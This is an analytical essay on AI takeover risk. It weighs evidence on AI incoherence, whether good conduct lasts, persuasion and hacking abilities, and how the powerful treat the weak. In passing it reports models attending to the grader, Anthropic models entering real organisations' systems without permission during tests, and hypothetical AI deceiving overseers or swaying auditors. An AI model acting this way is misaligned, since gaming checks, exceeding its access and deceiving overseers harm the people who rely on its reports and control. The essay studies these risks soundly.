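The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models, the bigger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced variance, as expected, but an agent in the real world often can't take back an action and try again.

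Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to act like a single-minded superintelligence that consistently pursues a wrong goal. Anthropic's incidents provide slight evidence of this inconsistency. The research model that stopped its attack carried on in most of the re-runs, so its good behaviour was partly luck.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, strongly criticizes this conclusion and objects that the paper doesn't use "incoherence" in its usual sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever go wrong, but it would count as almost totally incoherent because nearly all of its error comes from variance. A superintelligence could be incoherent in this sense and still be extremely good at getting what it wanted. One of the paper's authors replied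 that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence.

*Hot Mess* also drew a complaint about its experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the link between long reasoning and inconsistent answers might come from the questions, and would be weak evidence about the models.

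RobertM also claims that the method assumes away an AI that deceives people to pursue a hidden plan. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, answers that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want. That is true once the AI acts on its plan, but while it is still behaving well to win trust, it would give the right answers and show no error of either kind.

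The biggest limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tasks had clear right answers and they didn't think the training had aimed at the wrong thing. Where training does aim at the wrong thing, they worry that consistent error will dominate as models become more capable, because a better model will pursue the mistaken aim more reliably. The late version of o3, with its attention to the grader, looks like an example. *Hot Mess* therefore gives some reason to expect fewer goals that arise spontaneously, but it doesn't suggest that a badly chosen reward will do less harm.

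Amodei expects models to become more coherent over long periods, because they need to be to finish longer tasks. Companies are working towards this, since an agent that abandoned its task halfway through would be useless to customers, even if it posed no threat.

### Whether good conduct would last

Byrnes says that the behaviour of present models is no evidence either way about superintelligence. To explain why, he imagines sealing a very large number of language models for thousands of years in a box with a virtual world inside it. Humans left alone for that long invented language, science and industry without anyone sending them examples to copy.

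To do the same, the models would have to keep changing what they know and find some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, Byrnes thinks, mistakes would pile up until nothing worked. If they kept the ideas that led to good results, they would be selecting for success for centuries. That would gradually dilute the friendly character they had learned from human writing, and he expects the agents that come out of the box to be ruthless.

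A commenter on his essay made the good objection that humans in the box would also keep the ideas that worked, but they wouldn't all become ruthless, because their social instincts would guide what they did with those ideas. If a language model has picked up something like those instincts by imitation, it might keep them as it learned. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying mathematics, but it can't imitate the process by which Joe changes. That may be true, but it is a claim about what models can learn, and it doesn't show that a model that did learn this way would lose its scruples. Byrnes admits that he has to make up how such learning would work, because he doubts that language models could do it at all.

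Experiments on existing models address a small part of this question. In the o3 run, attention to the grader increased with more reinforcement learning, as Byrnes would expect. But when Kutasov and colleagues gave models documents about Claude's principles and then trained them with reinforcement learning, the improvement in the models' behaviour persisted and even grew. The results may differ because the o3 run aimed only at capability, while Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. If so, selection by results doesn't always remove good character, and much depends on which results developers select for. Both experiments were very short compared with a thousand years in a box.

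How much this evidence applies to superintelligence also depends on what kind of AI superintelligence develops from. If it develops from language models, experiments on what makes them kinder or more ruthless are relevant, though the effects could change as the models do. Byrnes thinks it will more likely come from a new kind of AI that learns without copying people. In that case, the friendly behavior of today's models is almost irrelevant, and the toy robot with the boxes may be a better guide.

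Neither case involved the kind of AI that MIRI worries about, one with a real chance of taking over. But people have been poor at predicting the behavior of even those models they can still stop. Anthropic examined its models before release and saw no sign of misconduct as serious as it later found. It had never tried a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve within the permitted limits and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

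## Whether greater intelligence brings power over the less intelligent

An AI with every reason to seek power would be harmless if it couldn't get any, so the argument needs a third premise, that greater intelligence brings power. The case for this premise usually starts from humans' power over other animals. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that this power comes from human intelligence, and that if people build machines more intelligent than themselves, they will therefore have to keep control forever of something more powerful than they are.

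He calls this the gorilla problem. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes him defining it as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Gorillas and humans descend from the same ancestors, who lived about ten million years ago according to the Taipei Times (2024), and they still share almost 98 per cent of their genes. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what humans do with forests, guns and nature reserves, and they have no say in it.

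Humans didn't need to hate gorillas for this to happen. A speaker for Big Think points out that people "just don't care about them enough" and never conspired against them. Russell's coffee robot likewise disabled a person without any ill will.

The comparison is imperfect because the ancestors of gorillas didn't design humans, whereas AI developers have some influence over what they make. It is also a single example, and other large animals provide much more evidence.

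### The loss of the large mammals

Gorillas have done better than many other large animals. In a 2024 review of extinctions, the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues counted 57 species of plant-eater weighing a tonne or more that were alive 50,000 years ago. Only 11 survive, including elephants and rhinoceroses. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and Australia's rhinoceros-sized marsupials died out.

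The timing and geography of the extinctions suggest that humans caused them. Australia and the Americas, where people were newcomers, lost most of their large mammals. Losses were far lower in Africa, where animals had lived beside humans and their ancestors for millions of years. Ground sloths died out on the American mainland roughly 11,000 years ago but survived thousands of years longer on Caribbean islands, which people reached later.

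Some researchers attribute the extinctions more to the climate, which changed sharply as the last ice age ended. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues compared dated remains from North America with estimates of temperature and human numbers. They found that the decline of the large animals matched the changes in temperature but not the growth of the human population. But most of the lost species had survived earlier swings in climate. Juraj Bergman and colleagues estimated the past numbers of 139 living species of large mammal from their DNA, and concluded in 2023 that these also fell in a pattern that fits the spread of humans better than the climate. Svenning's review finds little support for climate as a major cause anywhere. The cause is still disputed, particularly for North America, where people arrived at about the same time as warmer weather.

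If humans were the main cause of these extinctions, they did it with spears and fire, before anyone had invented writing. They probably didn't notice, because an elephant-sized animal breeds so slowly that light hunting can wipe it out over many human lifetimes. This supports the idea that indifference can do grave harm by itself. It is weaker evidence about intelligence. People with brains about as large as ours had existed for well over 100,000 years before most of these animals died out, so something besides the individual brain must have changed.

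### Knowledge that builds up

Grace thinks the main change was in how much people knew collectively. Her essay compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but very little of that intelligence was his. He also benefits from much better coordination, through banks and instant messages, whereas Alice's tribe might occasionally meet a few others to trade.

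Anthropologists call this build-up of shared knowledge cumulative culture. Joseph Henrich argues for its importance in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), partly through stories of explorers who lacked the local knowledge they needed. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in central Australia, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha ate, but they didn't prepare it safely. They grew weaker even when they had plenty to eat, and both died. A companion, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

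If this is right, we shouldn't expect building an AI as clever as one human to achieve much. Grace writes that intelligence at that level, without a culture, gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". An AI twice as clever as any human also wouldn't have technology twice as good, though it could afford a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, and they couldn't finish the remaining work almost immediately when John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, joined them.

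This is a strong objection to stories in which one slightly superhuman machine outwits the world within days. But intelligence still matters, because learning from other people's discoveries is itself a mental ability. A gorilla left in a university library would gain nothing from it. Humans needed both that ability and the accumulated discoveries, and an AI that already has the ability might learn from them quickly.

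### Clever individuals

Grace also questions whether the more intelligent party usually wins. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them and have no obvious advantage in controlling their surroundings. Among people, the biggest differences in power don't seem to match differences in intelligence. An IQ of 130, which is higher than about 98 per cent of people's, is associated with very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra income. Elected politicians are only modestly more intelligent than average. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, doesn't have major influence in the world. Many people who get rich by being clever, such as comedians and songwriters, do it by displaying their cleverness to an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become extremely rich.

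Grace argues that human skill can vary widely, in response to the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to show much. In the 1950s computers could play chess at an amateur level, but they didn't beat the world champion until 1997. A commenter on the essay adds that studies of income seldom look at people far above an IQ of 130, who may include many of the very rich.

The evidence about people is more relevant to a modestly superhuman AI than to a superintelligence. A clever woman in an ordinary town has neighbours who can understand most of what she is doing, outvote her and call the police. Her advantage in intelligence is small compared with their advantage in numbers. Comparing elephants with gnats isn't very informative either, because neither can build up knowledge over generations, which is what made humans so dangerous to mammoths.

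In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that worries about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed for thousands of years, but people have become vastly more powerful because they have better tools. AI is another such tool, so a rival AI would face humans who also had AI. Grace similarly argues that an AI agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who used an image generator.

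Another commenter on Grace's essay replies that if an AI is better than a human at every part of a job, two AIs working together will beat an AI working with a human, because the human only slows it down. Whether the delay matters depends on the job. Someone choosing a mortgage loses nothing by stopping to find a calculator, but in a fast-moving attack on a computer network, waiting for a person to approve each step could decide the result.

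### A country of geniuses

Most of these objections concern a single clever individual, but AI companies expect to build more than one. Amodei asks what would happen if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared in about 2027. He imagines 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. They can do anything a person can do through a computer, including giving people instructions and ordering materials, and can work on a task for weeks. He imagines so many because the computers used to train a model can later run millions of copies of it. Each copy might think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies can work separately or together, and developers can train groups of them for particular jobs.

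Amodei thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He treats whether it would choose to as the main uncertainty.

If "several years" means three, the 100,000 people on the Manhattan Project did 300,000 years of work. Fifty million minds working at ten times human speed would do 500 million years of work in one year. On paper, they could do as much work as the whole project in about five hours.

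In reality they couldn't, because much of the original work consisted of building huge plants and waiting for them to produce uranium and plutonium. Work of this kind takes

total time = physical time + thinking time ÷ speed-up

Suppose a new vaccine takes four years of thinking and six years of trials. If the thinking goes 100 times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 6.04. A millionfold speedup would save only about two more weeks. Better thinking might also reduce the number of trials needed, but it couldn't make a patient's immune system respond sooner. Amodei accepts that the speed of the physical world may limit the AI geniuses he imagines.

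#### Which objections survive

The example of Alice, the Stone Age genius, is a weak objection to Amodei's country of geniuses. Alice was weak because she had no inherited knowledge and few people to work with. Language models start with a large part of humanity's written knowledge, and their copies can work together. Grace guessed in 2022 that AI systems would easily do better than people both at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. She also wrote that only something the size of a society could be expected to achieve what a society does, and Amodei's fifty million geniuses would be that large.

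Some knowledge isn't written down, however. People learn a lot by copying habits, and even a factory's owner may not be able to explain the knowledge its designers built into it. An AI could learn some of this if people let it work alongside them. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, so the ideas of 50 million copies might be much less varied than those of 50 million people. If one copy is wrong about how a steelworks runs, the others probably are too.

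Some tasks may also leave little room to do better than humans. No machine can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and Grace suspects that AI won't be able to forecast the weather much further ahead than people do, because small errors grow quickly. In contests between two sides, an advantage may last only until the other side gets the same technology. Brilliant AI prosecutors, for example, would face brilliant AI defence lawyers. This is less reassuring if all the best lawyers are copies of one AI and have the same goal.

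The strongest surviving objection concerns how much of this labour an AI could use for its own purposes. Grace points out that AI systems with slightly more combined ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems that matched a million present-day civilisations probably could. Between those extremes, the danger depends on how much ability the systems have in total and how much of it goes to the tasks that people assigned. Fifty million geniuses would have little time to conspire if they spent their days doing accounts and writing computer programs for other people. Two kinds of evidence from 2026 give some idea of what they could achieve if they tried.

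### Persuasion

An AI without a body could still accomplish a great deal by persuading people to act for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

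The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something non-political, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Coaching didn't close the gap, though it let the debaters practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written in their place. The researchers estimate that none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the AI was on average.

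The AI won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The experiment therefore shows that speed, one of the advantages of Amodei's geniuses, can be enough to beat the best humans, but it provides little evidence that AI understands people more deeply than a champion debater does.

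In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased donations by about 7 pence a person, while the AI increased them by 21 pence. This shows an effect on what people do as well as on what they say. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The result doesn't refute them, because many people are glad to give a few pence to a children's charity.

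Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

Researchers had also paid these people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion that users hadn't asked for. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, it began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to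 distinguish from chance, although a more sensitive set of questions did detect a small effect. Other users had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to make its argument. It raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features to the site to encourage talk about economics. This explains only part of the difference, since users who did encounter the argument still changed their views far less than those who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues add that a determined company might do better, since they had told their chatbot to be restrained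 and hadn't trained it specially to persuade.

Both results fit Grace's view that ability isn't the same as influence. The AI could win arguments with people who were listening but couldn't make people listen. But an AI seeking power might need to convince only the few engineers who decide what it is allowed to do, rather than the whole public, and those engineers already spend hours a day discussing their work with it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it, but neither experiment tested this.

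### Breaking into computers

Hacking turns intelligence into power more directly, because whoever controls a company's computers can read its messages and may be able to move its money. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had given the network strong security and hadn't planted any vulnerabilities. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had announced the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

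According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing. A company that can afford one AI expert of this kind can therefore afford thousands, which was never true of human experts.

Thesis9 also lists reasons to interpret the test cautiously. The institute had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does. A break-in also doesn't give lasting control, because the owners can disconnect their machines and restore them from backups once they notice. The test is good evidence that AI can break into networks, but not that it could stay there while people tried to remove it.

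### Machines, money and permission

At the end of 2026, AI still depends on people for nearly everything physical. People build the chips, run the power stations and repair the cooling systems, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. Amodei replies that AI could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of robots. He also doubts that an AI needs a body to have control, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met, such as managers at a distant head office. An AI that worked through people in this way would need fewer robots, but it would depend more on their cooperation.

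An AI also faces financial and legal obstacles to gaining power. Its earnings ordinarily go to its owner. Grace observes that an AI that writes an advertisement gains only if it can slip in something that serves its own ends. Without the legal rights that people have, it is also at a disadvantage in trade and politics. Companies that can't tell what an AI values may, out of self-interest, prefer a slightly less capable combination of people and simpler tools.

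These restrictions protect people only as long as people keep them in place. Every useful job gives an AI some access, and a company that lets its agents order supplies without asking will move faster than one that doesn't. During tests, Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems without the organisations' permission. An AI that can't sign contracts or hold a bank account could also find a willing human to do so for it. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems own nothing, can't vote and are treated with suspicion by almost everyone, but speak so movingly that there is a constant risk of people handing them power out of pity.

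Grace therefore expects any loss of control to be slower than in the usual stories, which would give people time to respond. She still says that AI systems might take power in the long run as they become more capable. Human ancestors were no great threat to gorillas for millions of years, but gorillas couldn't have used that time to prepare. Humans can, provided that they notice how much control they are handing to AI systems while they can still take it back.

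## How powerful people and groups treat weaker ones

The fourth premise is that the powerful harm the weak when their interests conflict. If it is false, an AI that gained power over people might still leave them in peace. Philosophers were debating this premise centuries before anyone worried about AI, and human history has many cases to test it against.

### What the strong owe the weak

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Hobbes thinks that people living without a government would be at war, every man against every man. Nobody could enforce a law, so there would be no law, and "nothing can be unjust". Everyone has a reason to escape this condition because nobody is safe. Hobbes points out that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Even the strongest man has to sleep, so he too gains from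 a government that punishes murder.

This gives no reason for restraint to someone who has nothing to fear from other people. Hobbes accepted that later in the book, when he explained God's right to rule. He wrote that a man with irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. A superintelligence that no alliance of humans could hurt would be in the same position.

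Hume, in *Of Justice*, thinks the rules of justice exist because they are useful, and that they lapse where they are useless. If nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a drowning man for grabbing someone else's plank. Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", but we would owe them no justice. They would own nothing that we wanted for ourselves, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

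Hume says animals are plainly in this situation. Europeans, he says, were tempted to see American Indians in the same way, and so threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". They did not give the Indians even gentle usage, although the Indians could fight back. He says the men of many nations also kept women in something like slavery. Men acting together were strong enough to keep this up forever, but he thought women could usually charm individual men into siding with them. His explanation is dated, but he had noticed that a weak group may gain a lot from friends inside the strong one.

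In the takeover calculation, the peace Hobbes describes depends mainly on keeping the attacker's chance of success low. When success is nearly certain, the gentle treatment Hume describes depends on the attacker's aversion to harm. Hume took that aversion for granted because he was writing about humans. An AI without it might not offer even gentle treatment.

Many philosophers think Hume gets justice wrong. A newborn baby can't make anyone feel its resentment, but a guardian who steals its inheritance is unjust as well as unkind. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1990 that people don't get their rights from their ability to contribute or to make trouble. In his view, rights can rest on characteristics such as the ability to suffer. Martha Nussbaum has made a similar case for animals and for people with severe disabilities.

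The fourth premise is about how the strong behave toward the weak. The objection may well be right about what the strong owe the weak, but it affects the premise only if enough powerful agents believe it and act on it, which is an empirical question.

### Raids among chimpanzees

Neighbouring groups of chimpanzees live much as Hobbes described, with no government above them and no way to make a treaty. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities that scientists had watched for a combined 426 years. They counted 152 killings that observers had seen, inferred or suspected.

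Chimpanzees killed each other more often where there were more males and where they lived closer together. Some anthropologists had blamed the killings on people, who cut down forests and sometimes fed the animals, but the records didn't support this. The most violent community, at Ngogo in Uganda, lived in fairly undisturbed forest and nobody had ever fed it, while the site that people had altered most had no killings.

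Chimpanzees seldom meet outsiders, yet in the better-documented killings 62 of 99 victims came from another community. In the 30 attacks between communities for which Wilson and colleagues knew how many adults and adolescents were on each side, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. A group that size can kill a lone male with little risk of injury, and the researchers conclude that chimpanzees kill to get rid of rivals when the risk to themselves is low.

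The ratio means that most killings happen when the attackers have a huge advantage. It doesn't tell us whether a huge advantage usually leads to a killing, because that would require counting the times when a large party met a lone stranger and let him go. The attackers did sometimes show limited restraint, taking an infant from its mother and killing it but leaving her alive when they could apparently have killed her too.

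The Ngogo chimpanzees had something to gain from killing their neighbours. They killed 21 of them between 1998 and 2008, and in 2009 they took over land where many of the victims had lived, which made their territory 22 per cent larger. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. The trees in the territory weren't fruiting more than before, so good fruiting years don't explain the change. This is a before-and-after comparison of one community, but the change is large.

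The same community later split in two. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026), the two halves had separate territories by 2018, and over the next six years the western group made at least 24 attacks on the central group's adult males and infants. The attackers and their victims had spent years in one community, and they didn't differ in language, religion or ideology. The western group was also smaller, with 83 members to the central group's 107. So the numbers present where the two sides meet may matter more to an attacker than each side's total strength.

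Great inequality doesn't produce the same violence everywhere. Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in 92 years of watching bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. They think this is partly because bonobos live where they can stay together in larger parties, so a gang rarely finds one alone. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* suggests a similar explanation for differences among chimpanzees. Where food is plentiful and predictable, males and females can travel in large mixed parties, which makes encounters with neighbours more equal. Chimpanzees at Taï, in Ivory Coast, killed few outsiders even when the forest held more chimpanzees. If more equal encounters are the reason, rough equality kept the peace without anyone agreeing to it.

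### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

People can plan further ahead than chimpanzees, and they can also make and break alliances. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a much larger society, and that an AI might do the same.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage, lost control of the city, escaped with heavy losses, and came back the next year and destroyed it. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. He told the emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting, and ruled through him for months. Neither man had much support from home, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that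 had come to arrest him.

Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons can explain this. The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, but their enemies could and did kill them. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, taught them to use it and sailed away. He guesses that the difference was the conquistadors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. They could tell which promises they could safely break, while the local rulers kept misjudging them. This suggests that a conflict involving AI could be between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots. By the time the group with AI advisers wins, the advisers might be the real rulers.

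Fewer than one in a hundred of those who besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, were Spaniards, according to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*. Most of the besiegers were local people, and many had been subjects of the Aztecs. In late June 1521 the defenders killed or captured about 80 Spaniards in one battle, and tens of thousands of the Spaniards' local allies went home. They returned in July, when the city was starving and sick with smallpox and looked likely to fall. Fighting in and around the old empire then went on until 1547. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall rejects the more general idea that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards brought down great empires at stunning speed.

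Kokotajlo's own figures also show that most of Cortés's force was local, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors in the final assault. His main disagreement with the historians is about who was using whom. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades and saw a chance to overturn their rule. In that part of the world, a victorious state usually taxed the losers and left them to run their own affairs, but Spain meant to govern directly. The Tlaxcalans had reasonably judged the newcomers by every conqueror they had known. People who helped an AI, or a company that controlled one, could make the same kind of mistake.

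Disease also made the conquest much easier. An epidemic reached Peru before the Spaniards did and killed the Inca ruler Wayna Qhapaq in 1528, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7*. Two of his sons then fought a civil war, and EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* describes how Pizarro took advantage of it. Local allies mattered in Peru too. HistoryNet reports that when the Incas besieged Cuzco in 1536, the 196 Spaniards inside had about 500 Chachapoya and Cañari warriors with them.

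When readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories. His best evidence is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized ports around the Indian Ocean from rich states with plenty of gunpowder. Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he too depended on local allies, and he wanted harbours, which are much easier to take than empires.

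Luck is harder to assess because failed expeditions are less famous. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that came to arrest Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Kokotajlo is right that three great conquests by men from one corner of Europe are unlikely to be pure chance, but they are much stronger evidence that such conquests can happen than of how often they would.

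How the victors behaved afterwards bears more directly on the fourth premise. The Spaniards bargained with their allies while they needed them and broke many of the treaties once they didn't. Tlaxcala did better than most allies and kept some self-government for the rest of the century, while its men continued to fight in Spain's wars from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. The Tlaxcalans also told the king a version of their history that left out their early battles against Cortés.

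Some people in Spain objected to all this on moral grounds, and the king listened. The New Laws of 1542 forbade the enslavement of Indians and limited the settlers' right to their labour. The settlers in Peru had soldiers and stood to lose from these limits. Led by Pizarro's brother Gonzalo, they revolted and killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. The Crown withdrew one of the most important limits before it defeated Gonzalo.

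### Rulers and the people they need

Rulers also have more power than the people they rule, and some treat those people well. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on whether rulers are kind. In their selectorate theory, the selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. It may be about half the voters in a democracy or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

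To take an invented example, a ruler has £100 million to spend on keeping the coalition happy. The ruler can hand out cash, or build a water system that is worth £50 to every person in the country. Cash pleases the coalition more when

budget ÷ number of people in the coalition > value of the water system to each person

A ruler with 1,000 essential supporters can give each of them £100,000 in cash, which is worth far more to them than the water system. With 10 million, the cash comes to only £10 each, so the ruler builds the water system. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when there are 2 million of them. A selfish ruler who needs the support of enough people will therefore do much of what a generous one would. The ruler can also pay supporters less when they are easy to replace, because anyone who defects may lose everything.

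Bueno de Mesquita illustrates this with Leopold II, who was king of Belgium and also personally owned the Congo. His values were presumably the same in both places, but in Belgium he needed the cooperation of an elected parliament, which restricted child labour and widened the vote during his reign. In the Congo he needed little more than an armed force, and his agents made people gather rubber on pain of mutilation or death.

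The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of it disappears when the analysis properly adjusts for how democratic each country is. Bueno de Mesquita's group ran new tests and defended the theory. The question is hard to settle partly because a large winning coalition is one of the things that make a country democratic, so its effect is hard to separate from those of courts, newspapers and habit.

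A government that sells oil depends less on its people than one that lives on taxes, which needs people who work and are willing to pay. Political scientists call the harm this does the resource curse. Michael Ross found in 2001, using data from 113 countries, that states which depended more on oil were less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no such effect in general. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over the oil from foreign companies and began to receive most of the money.

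Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so oil money doesn't have to corrupt a government that other institutions already restrain. Some rulers with oil also treat their citizens generously. Qatar gives its citizens free schooling and health care and charges them no income tax, but they have little say in how the country is run. The foreign workers who make up most of the population get much less. Rulers who don't need people can still treat them well, but the people can't do much if they don't.

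### If institutions needed people less

In most oil states, the ruler still depends on human soldiers, officials and engineers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI took over these jobs as well. They argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also work fairly well for people because they can't run without human participation. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

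A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from providing it, and because the customer has money, usually from another job. In America, pay for work stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending was recently around 70 per cent. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxed AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy.

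The change could be greatest in the police and the army. A ruler can't harm soldiers' families too badly, because the soldiers may overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI-controlled weapons might do none of these things, and a ruler could use AI surveillance to stop a protest before it began. No ideology hostile to all humans has lasted long enough to cause the most harm it could, because it needed living humans to spread it. An ideology that AI systems could spread would not have that limit.

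This could happen without any AI seeking power, because competition pushes companies and countries to let AI decide more. Parents and firms may stop paying for training in work they expect AI to do soon, which would make people less useful and speed up the change. Politicians could try to protect people's jobs by law, but the companies that gain from AI would have more money every year to spend on lobbying them. Kulveit and colleagues add that making each AI do what its designers want wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the designers face the same pressures.

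In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is growing quickly. Which happens depends partly on how much it costs to treat people kindly. If AI made a government enormously wealthy, the government could keep everyone comfortable for a tiny share of its income, so a little goodwill might be enough. That cost would rise as AI systems found new uses for the land and energy people need.

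The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this story leaves out the people and that its feedback always makes matters worse. Companies grow richer, gain influence and then grow richer still, while society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies contain groups that notice what is happening to them, disagree about it and fight back. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who writes that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

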